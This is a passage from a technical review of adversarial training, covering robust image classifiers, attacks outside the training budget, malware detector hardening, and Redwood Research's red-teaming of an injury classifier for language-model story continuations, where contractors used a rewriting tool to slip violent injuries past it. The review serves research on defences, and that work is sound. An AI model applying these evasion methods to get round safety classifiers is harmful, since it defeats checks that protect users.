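where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last, $E$, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. Bartoldson and colleagues let $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, so they could also estimate what perfect synthetic images would achieve.

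According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training computation scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. With good synthetic images, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate.

The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the little over $10^{21}$ their record network used. They estimate that 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation.

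### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images it got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, some of which showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave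 the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. Changes of 8/255 are usually too small to alter the correct label, but they sometimes do in these small, blurry photographs.

A classifier should not be expected to give an attacked image its original label when that label no longer fits. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so they account for some of its errors but far from most.

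The often-quoted figure that 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is probably too high. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. The larger figure comes from the human participants' overall error rate of 9.5%, which includes ordinary mistakes. Participants were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got between 11% and 15% of the unaltered ones wrong. The sample was also very small, consisting of three researchers who knew the purpose of the study, and nobody checked the assumption that people would get the other 7,371 images right.

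The share of invalid images also varies with the network the attacker uses. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. If that trend continues, attacks on more robust networks will produce more images that fool people, and the highest possible score on this test will fall.

### How far to trust the forecast

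The formula deserves some trust at sizes close to those Bartoldson and colleagues tested. It accurately predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic images that they left out of the fitting, and settings chosen with its help achieved a new record.

The forecast for $10^{30}$ operations extrapolates far beyond the data. By Bartoldson and colleagues' own rule for calculating training compute, the runs behind the formula used between about $2 \times 10^{17}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That range spans a factor of about 1,000, and the forecast extends it by a further factor of four billion. Bartoldson and colleagues say that better algorithms and designs could reduce the compute needed, but the formula can't predict by how much, because all the runs used one family of networks, WideResNets, and one training method, TRADES.

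The estimate is especially sensitive to small errors because the target is so close to the curve's plateau. Suppose the remaining distance to the plateau halves each time computation grows tenfold. Moving the target from two points below the plateau to one point below it would then require ten times as much computation, and no amount of computation would reach a target above the plateau. The human score and the predicted plateau are both uncertain by at least a few points, so the true requirement could differ from $10^{30}$ by many factors of ten.

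The predicted plateau is more believable than the estimate of how much compute it would take to reach it. A second, more complicated formula gave a similar value for the loss that remains at unlimited scale (0.52 instead of 0.48), and invalid images give an independent reason to expect a ceiling below 100%. The exact height of the plateau is still a guess, because the best score since then, 75%, is too far below 90% to test it.

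## Does the robustness carry over to attacks not used in training?

Most of the robust accuracies so far were measured against the same kind of change used in training, usually up to 8/255 per brightness value. Attackers can also make larger changes, spread the changes differently over the pixels, rotate the image, or cover it with artificial snow. Adversarial training helps somewhat against larger changes of the same kind, but much less against the others.

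### Larger budgets

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at five budgets and tested each version at all five. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 steps.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
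| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu's conclusion that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others seems too harsh for these figures. A network trained at 4/255 has most of the robustness at 8/255 that training at 8/255 would have given it, and even training at 1/255 is far better than no adversarial training. The decline is steeper on CIFAR-100, where training at 1/255 gives 5.1% at 8/255 and training at 8/255 gives 20.1%.

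Their own method trains one network for all five budgets and gives it the budget $\epsilon$ as a second input. A small added network turns $\epsilon$ into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the main network's internal values $F(x)$:

$$\big(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)\big)\,F(x) + B(\epsilon).$$

On CIFAR-10 this network matched or beat the best row of the table at almost every budget, but only when Hou and Liu gave it the attacker's budget as an input, which a deployer wouldn't know. With that input fixed at 8/255, it scored 87.4% without an attack and 45.2% at 8/255, still better than ordinary PGD training at 8/255. With the input fixed at zero, which underestimates the attacker, accuracy at 8/255 was only 11.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the harder tests, a larger network scored only 21.8% at 8/255 with this method, compared with 39.6% with ordinary PGD training at that budget.

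### Why a box doesn't protect a ball

If an image has only two pixel values, the changes to them, $r_1$ and $r_2$, define a point in the plane. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows every point in a square that extends 0.3 from the origin in each direction along both axes. An $L_1$ budget limits $|r_1| + |r_2|$, so a budget of 0.5 allows a diamond with its tips 0.5 from the origin on each axis. An $L_2$ budget allows a disc.

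Suppose classifier A makes an error when $r_1 > 0.4$, and classifier B when $r_1 + r_2 > 0.55$.

| Allowed changes | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Square, $L_\infty$ budget 0.3 | Safe: $r_1$ reaches 0.3 | Error at the corner, where the sum is 0.6 |
| Diamond, $L_1$ budget 0.5 | Error at the tip, where $r_1$ is 0.5 | Safe: the sum reaches 0.5 |
| Disc, $L_2$ budget 0.42 | Error: $r_1$ reaches 0.42 | Error: the sum reaches 0.59 |

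The square extends furthest along the diagonals and the diamond along the axes. Training against changes inside the square pushes the boundary away from its corners but can leave the boundary close to the tips of the diamond.

For a linear classifier with score $s$ and weights $w$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has these sizes:

$$L_\infty:\ \frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i|}, \qquad L_2:\ \frac{|s|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}, \qquad L_1:\ \frac{|s|}{\max_i |w_i|}.$$

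An $L_\infty$ attacker changes every input feature at once and so exploits all the weights, while an $L_1$ attacker puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. A classifier that relies on a few large weights can therefore resist the $L_\infty$ attacker and fail against the $L_1$ attacker.

A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands all $L_\infty$ changes within a budget of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand $L_2$ changes only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual $L_2$ budget.

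A classifier can still be safe in both the square and the diamond, for example if it errs only when $r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 > 0.51$. Whether a developer can use such a boundary depends on where the other class lies.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks. They used Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. As before, an $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make the weak features of a class +1 input look like those of class −1. An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature of a class −1 input. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution, with a strong feature that usually points to +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. A classifier can't tell which class such an input came from,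 so its average error rate over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

This conflict was milder in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 scored 71.0% under $L_\infty$ attacks but only about 19% under $L_1$ attacks with a budget of 7.84. Robustness transferred much better in the other direction, with a network trained on $L_1$ attacks scoring 53.4% under $L_\infty$ attacks. On MNIST, an $L_\infty$-trained network scored 11.3% under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 2.

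### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, the angle and the two shifts, so it can try a grid of 775 combinations. In the table, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly for every combination on the grid.

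| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 1.2% | 6.0% | not given |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random ones | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

$L_\infty$ training hardly helped against rotations on CIFAR-10 and did serious harm on MNIST. Training on rotations worked much better, especially when the training program tried ten random rotations of each image and used the one with the highest loss. This search made training take about six times as much computation as ordinary training. The result is good evidence for searching for errors during training, because training on random rotations of the same size without the search helped much less on photographs.

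Gradient attacks are bad at finding the worst rotation. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a gradient attack with 200 steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. A developer who tested rotations only with a gradient attack would greatly overestimate robustness.

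### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack that might occur, and Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. The first runs all the attacks on each image and trains the classifier on the result with the highest loss. The second trains it on all the results. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of two attacks works better on each image.

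| Training | $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ | $L_\infty$ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, highest loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Both, all results | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row is the accuracy of the weaker of the two specialised networks against its own attack. Training on both attacks came within about five points of that accuracy, a modest loss for so much extra coverage. Computation is a larger obstacle because it grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

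When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together on MNIST, it seemed to resist gradient attacks in all three norms, but attacks without gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Training with PGD had produced gradient masking, because the network's first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. This is a sound defence against small $L_\infty$ changes, since most MNIST pixels are black and the attacker can't raise them above the threshold. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient is zero until they cross, so PGD misses these attacks.

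An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, such as a smaller rotation with a smaller $L_\infty$ perturbation. This mix lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy by only three points. Training on a list of attacks therefore doesn't make a network fully robust even to combinations of those attacks.

### Snow, warping and other unforeseen changes

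Developers can't anticipate every attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well networks resist attacks that weren't used in their training. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks: $L_1$ changes, smooth warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow, and a striped noise pattern. The snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the snowflakes to cause an error. They scored each network against each attack, with 100 meaning that it did as well as networks trained against that attack.

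An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training on $L_\infty$ attacks raised the average to 42.3 at a budget of 4/255, but it fell to 31.8 when the training budget was increased to 32/255. Over the same range, the score under $L_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the network was improving. Training on $L_2$ attacks did better, with a best average of 50.7. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks to the $L_2$ training doubled the computation and raised the average to only 50.9.

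In a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) designed more attacks and tested newer networks on all of ImageNet. Each attack runs PGD on hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, instead of on the pixels. The "unforeseen" column gives average accuracy under eight of these attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Unforeseen | Snow | Warping |
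|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 11.9% |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 39.1% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 42.6% |

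The three ResNet-50 rows are the fairest comparison because only the training differs. Adversarial training gave small but real protection against attacks it hadn't used, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. DINOv2, a large network trained without adversarial examples, had the highest average but scored 15.3% under $L_\infty$ attacks, so accuracy under those attacks is a poor predictor of accuracy under the others.

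These measurements are several years old, and a newer study is more encouraging. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small image collections, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. It tested them on clean images, on $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. The best network, a convolutional one with about 90 million parameters, was pretrained on a large labelled collection and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the six collections and five tests. On two of the collections, the best networks scored above 80% in every test.

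Networks that did well in one test usually did well in the others. The average rank correlation was 0.80, with 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. But a rank correlation measures only how similar the networks' rankings are across tests, so it could be high even if every network lost half its accuracy under a new attack. The corruptions were also much easier than Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised snow, because they weren't chosen to cause errors. The study gives good reasons to start from a large pretrained network, but it can't show how much of the wider robustness comes from adversarial training, because every network in it had adversarial fine-tuning.

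### Training on edits from a generative model

Test generators built on generative models change features such as pose or slant, so training on their output might protect against changes that pixel budgets exclude. The existing evidence is indirect because Yuan and colleagues retrained networks on DeepWalk's edits but tested them only on unaltered images. A proper test would train a network against such edits, then attack it with both new edits and PGD.

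Rotation is the closest case to generative edits in which someone has tested a network against both the changes it was trained on and pixel attacks. Like those edits, it changes the whole image in a way that people ignore. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only on rotations and shifts scored about 83% against new ones and 0.0% against $L_\infty$ pixel attacks. The same may well happen with generative edits. If a dog's fragile texture pattern survives a change of pose, it still predicts the label in every edited image, so training doesn't push the network to discard it. Training on generative edits would therefore probably give some protection against those edits and almost none against pixel attacks. Edits that scramble the fragile patterns might protect better against pixel attacks, but that would need testing.

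### Black-box attacks on robust networks

Adversarial training uses white-box attacks, but most real attackers have no access to the weights. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested ImageNet networks against more than a dozen black-box attacks with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of images whose label changed. LGV uses a surrogate model, and BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries to the target.

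| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack, mostly white-box | not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |

In these tests, robustness to white-box attacks carries over very well to black-box attacks. Part of the reason is that the surrogates were ordinary networks. With robust surrogates, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose to 12.6%. But Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, also became much less effective.

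One defence, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network as MixedNUTS does, ranked second among the tested networks under AutoAttack. But several attacks made on surrogate networks fooled it more often than they fooled much older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks made on ordinary surrogates transfer to its ordinary network.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that adversarial training also gives some attackers an advantage. Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels, such as HopSkipJump, estimate which way the decision boundary faces. This works better when the boundary is flat, and adversarial training flattens it. Compared with HopSkipJump, GeoDA, which is designed for flat boundaries, did about as well on an ordinary ResNet-50 but found much smaller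 changes on a robust one. DeepFool also needed a median of two rounds on a robust network, compared with four on an ordinary one.

They measured the effect by dividing the size of the change needed to fool the robust network by the size needed to fool the ordinary one. For DeepFool, the $L_2$ sizes were 3.618 and 0.209, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was lower for the label-only attacks, and lowest when those attacks used few queries. They conclude that adversarial training helps less against realistic attackers.

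The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion. With few queries, a label-only attack has only found changes far larger than the smallest that would fool either network. If it has reached a change of 10 on the ordinary network and 15 on the robust one, the ratio is only 1.5, but both changes are too large to be much use to an attacker. The robust network required the larger change for every attack and number of queries compared. Flatness may help an attacker choose a method, but these results give no evidence that adversarial training makes a network easier to fool with labels alone.

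### Robust networks and human categories

If adversarial training made networks rely on the same features as people, robust networks should also agree with people about unusual images far from any photograph in the training set. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet networks trained at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255:

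1. Choose two of the networks and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Search the inputs of a GAN for an image that the first network confidently labels "lion" and the second "race car".
3. Keep the three most divisive images for each combination, which gives 1,008 in all.
4. Show each image to ten people and ask which of the two classes it belongs to.

The 60 participants mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a participant's answer about 86% of the time. When tested on the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

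That result is partly forced by the design. For each image, the two networks always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' scores have to average about 50%. A network that categorised images as people do could still have scored far above the others, but none did, even on images where all ten people agreed.

More informative results come from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the search could look for images that confuse robust networks but not for images that confuse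 people. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgment.

The results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, because adversarial training controls a network's outputs only within a small distance of its training images, and the GAN's images are much farther away. People can still classify most of those images, so a test generator that searches there will probably find many errors in even the most robust networks.

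## Does retraining help malware detectors and text classifiers?

Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, because nobody compares an altered program with the original. The program only has to run and still do harm. An altered sentence has to keep the part of its meaning that determines the correct label, but it can share very few words with the original.

In both domains, the norm of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct label stays the same. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" can reverse a text's correct label, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Developers have to check directly whether an altered program still works, and they usually need people to read altered text.

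### Changes that a real program can carry

Most malware detectors convert a program into a list of features before they classify it. For an Android app, these might be 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to read the user's contacts. A gradient shows which feature changes would lower the detector's score, but often no working program has the resulting combination of features.

An invented detector shows why this matters for training. It flags any app that scores above 1. Reading contacts adds 2 to the score, sending text messages adds 1.5, and each of six harmless functions subtracts 0.5. An app that steals contacts and sends them out by text scores 3.5. A gradient attack that is allowed to change two features switches off the two large ones, and the score falls to 0. But an app without those features steals nothing, so the altered input no longer describes malware. A real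 attacker would keep both features and add the six harmless functions, which lowers the score to 0.5.

If the developer trains on the gradient attack's input with the label "malicious", the detector learns to flag apps that neither read contacts nor send messages. Training on the real attacker's app instead pushes the weights of the harmless functions towards zero. If no negative weights remained, adding functions could never lower the score, but the detector could no longer use those harmless functions to recognize ordinary apps.

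*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on a component of a well-known commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did when run on an isolated machine, including which files it opened and which system functions it called. The researchers ran 26,200 Windows programs, 17,600 of them malware from three families. They trained one model to separate malware from harmless software and another to tell the malware families apart.

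The researchers used reinforcement learning to search for altered reports that fooled the detector, allowing only changes that working malware could produce. After each search, they added the altered reports to the original data and trained the detector for one more pass. They repeated the search and training 15 times. For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector and ran it on held-out malware.

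The table shows how often that attacker succeeded when it could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes to a report.

| Training | Malware or harmless: 1,000 / 2,000 changes | Which family: 1,000 / 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% / 80.2% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% / 71.8% | 99.5% / 99.8% |
| Training on feasible changes | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

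Before retraining, ten changes were often enough to evade detection. Gradient-based training, the standard method for images, made almost no difference to evasion. Training on feasible changes nearly eliminated it, even though the attacker was allowed many changes relative to the average report's 1,000 or so entries. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99% for every model.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tracked which parts of a report determined the detector's answer. The model that separates malware from harmless software relied heavily on files at first, but less as retraining went on. In the retrained model that sorts malware into families, the most important entries were the system functions that a program calls, which are the only entries the attacker could add to but not replace. Retraining apparently shifted the detector from fragile features to ones the attacker had less control over.

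The near-zero figures apply only to the changes the researchers listed, because the attacker used the same list in training and in the final test. The researchers also altered the reports rather than the programs. They estimated that running every altered program would have lengthened one training session from 45 hours to about seven years, so they checked by hand that a few such changes worked in real programs.

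They also offer a theorem that a detector resists evasion with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1-p$. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it helps a developer only if the search finds the best attacker. Reinforcement learning can miss good strategies, just as PGD can miss errors in an image network.

### The choice of attacker

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) compared two white-box attackers as sources of training data for Android malware detectors. Both could make only additions that leave an app's own behaviour intact, and both drew on the same stock of additions but searched it in different ways. The greedy attacker picked the additions that lowered the detector's score most for each app. The other used reinforcement learning to learn a general strategy that it could apply to any app.

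The researchers hardened seven kinds of detector for 15 rounds with examples from one attacker, then tested each hardened detector against both attackers. The table shows the share of malware that evaded three of the detectors, and the average for all seven. A linear SVM adds up weighted features, a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and HCC is a neural network that learns to group similar apps.

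| Attack in the test | Source of training examples | Linear SVM | Random forest | HCC | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 9.8% | 1.9% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Learned | Greedy | 99.9% | 77.4% | 25.7% | 62.4% |
| Greedy | Learned | 10.1% | 3.7% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100.0% | 7.8% | 46.6% | 35.6% |

Testing a retrained detector only with the attack that supplied its training data can make it look more robust than it is. After training on greedy examples, the random forest let through only 7.8% of malware under the greedy attack but 77.4% under the learned one. Fifteen rounds of training on greedy examples did not make the linear SVM more robust, even against the greedy attack. Training on the learned attacker's examples protected most detectors against both attacks, although the greedy attack still evaded HCC about half the time.

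McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. The greedy attacker reuses the same few additions, while the other tries many different approaches, and the researchers kept every successful app it produced while learning. This probably also gave them more examples per app, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Finding new errors took more effort as the detectors improved. With a fixed amount of searching, the number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the attacker's training every five rounds. Retraining made the detectors moderately worse on ordinary apps. In the first month of testing, it lowered the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100.

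### New kinds of change, and new malware

A developer can't list every change that attackers will make. To measure how much this matters, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the additions. While the attacker was limited to the same half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker the other half in steps, and its success rate rose to 91.3%. Against detectors hardened on greedy examples, the success rate was higher throughout, rising from 49.5% to 96.1%.

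This is strong evidence that the protection depends on the list of changes used in training. The 0% in the 2024 study of Windows malware may therefore apply only to changes on that study's list, because the study never tested the detector on any others.

Malware and ordinary apps also change for reasons unrelated to any particular detector. Developers usually respond by labelling some new apps every month and updating the detector. McFadden and colleagues followed five maintenance schemes over three years, using 400 newly labelled apps a month for the schemes that required them.

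| Maintenance | Average F1 | Malware evading detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening at the start, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updating a hardened detector on ordinary new apps reduced its robustness, plausibly because staying robust did not lower the training loss on those apps. Adding a round of adversarial examples to each update preserved both robustness and accuracy.

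The evasion rates in this table make the detectors look more robust than they are, though, because the attackers never adapted their strategies to the updated detectors. In the earlier test, the learned attack succeeded 9.9% of the time against hardened detectors, compared with 0.1% here. An attacker who kept learning would probably evade even the best of these schemes more than 0.6% of the time.

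### Wrong labels in the training data

Adversarial malware can also damage a detector if it enters the training data with the wrong label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured how much label errors matter. They altered tens of thousands of Windows malware files with existing tools and added some of them to the training data of a detector built from decision trees. Across runs, altered files made up 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share of them labelled "harmless" ranged from none to all.

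On the collection the researchers had sorted by malware family, 26.1% of held-out altered files evaded the detector before retraining. Adding altered files to the training data generally lowered that rate when all their labels were correct, and usually did even when 10% were wrong. Once 20% were wrong, retraining raised the evasion rate, however many altered files the researchers added. When altered files made up only 0.5% of the training data but were all labeled "harmless", evasion rose to 92.8%.

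The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996 in that case, so a developer who checked only those files would have noticed nothing. On a second, more varied collection, the evasion rate was 72.9% before training, and training still helped when 20% of the labels were wrong.

These label errors differ from the ones that test generators make. Košťál and Jureček simulated a developer who labels new files with another classifier, which the altered malware has also fooled. Copying the original file's label avoids this mistake but creates another if the alteration breaks the program, because the developer then trains the detector to flag a file that does nothing. The researchers didn't check whether their altered files still ran.

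The reduction in evasion was also measured only on held-out files made with the same tools as the training files, and nobody attacked the retrained detectors. Some of the gain may come from recognising traces that those tools leave behind.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

No program can reliably tell whether a rewritten passage still has the same correct label, so researchers often pay people to write adversarial text and label it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a task where it wanted almost no errors. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts. A classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a person or an animal. Injuries as minor as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death.

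The researchers first trained the classifier, a language model with 304 million parameters, on excerpts from fan fiction with machine-written continuations. They then ran three rounds of attack, each with a different method:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they believed contained an injury but to which the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of containing one.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe.
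3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

After each round, people labelled the new passages and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. In the rounds that relied on contractors, the researchers also updated the classifier under attack once, partway through.

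| Source | Passages for training | Labelled as containing an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why the labelling was necessary. Only about 6,400 of the 18,910 adversarial passages received the label "injury", although the attacks were meant to find injuries that the classifier had missed. The classifier had been right about many of the others. Copying the intended label without asking anyone could have put thousands of wrong labels into the training data.

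To keep the amount of data constant, they also removed a random fan fiction passage for every adversarial passage they added, so every classifier trained on 166,210 passages. Any improvement therefore had to come from the content of the new passages. Most of the image studies of a single round of retraining had no such control.

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by having contractors attack the finished classifiers and recording how long they took to find each new error. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

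| Attack | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Three rounds of training doubled the work needed to find an error with a fresh attack. But the tool nearly cancelled that gain. Contractors who used it on the hardened classifier needed only six minutes more per error than contractors who attacked the original without it.

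In a larger test, the researchers gave contractors a randomly chosen classifier each day without telling them which one it was. Most of the passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its remaining errors were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove rather than new ones it had created. This is more encouraging than the linear cat-and-dog example, where correcting one error produced another.

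The errors also seemed to become less serious. One researcher rated ten passages aimed at each classifier, without knowing which classifier each was aimed at, and found those aimed at the hardened classifiers somewhat milder. Many were borderline. The people who labelled the test passages disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial ones and 0.39% of the ordinary ones. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into finding passages that the classifier accepted but other people would agree described an injury.

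On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. The researchers had set a very strict threshold for both classifiers, rejecting any continuation given more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This explains much of the low failure rate. It also threw out about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could generate another continuation. With only two misses per classifier, the test was too small to detect a moderate improvement.

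### Redwood's reassessment

That September, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, Ziegler regretted that the original announcement had made the results sound better than they were. The project had aimed for a classifier that let through no injuries anyone could find, and it fell well short.

Two follow-up checks were especially discouraging. In one, the researchers used an ordinary 50% threshold instead of the strict one, and the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most contained an injury. It had barely learned to recognise the kind of passage it had trained on, perhaps because the model was too small. In the other, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a character plainly dies violently. The classifier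 gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

dmz suggests several reasons. The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline passages, and the training data contained few blatant injuries of the kind that still got through. Many contractors also found a trick that worked and kept using it, because the classifier changed only once while they were working with the tool. Frequent updates would have blocked each trick early and forced them to look for others.

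Most importantly, Ziegler suspected that much of the doubling in search time might come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust elsewhere. The fresh attack can't rule this out, because contractors supplied both the training passages and the test attacks, using similar methods. Ziegler didn't conclude that adversarial training fails on tasks like this, since poor choices in the training process could also explain the results.

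### Human-written errors over many rounds

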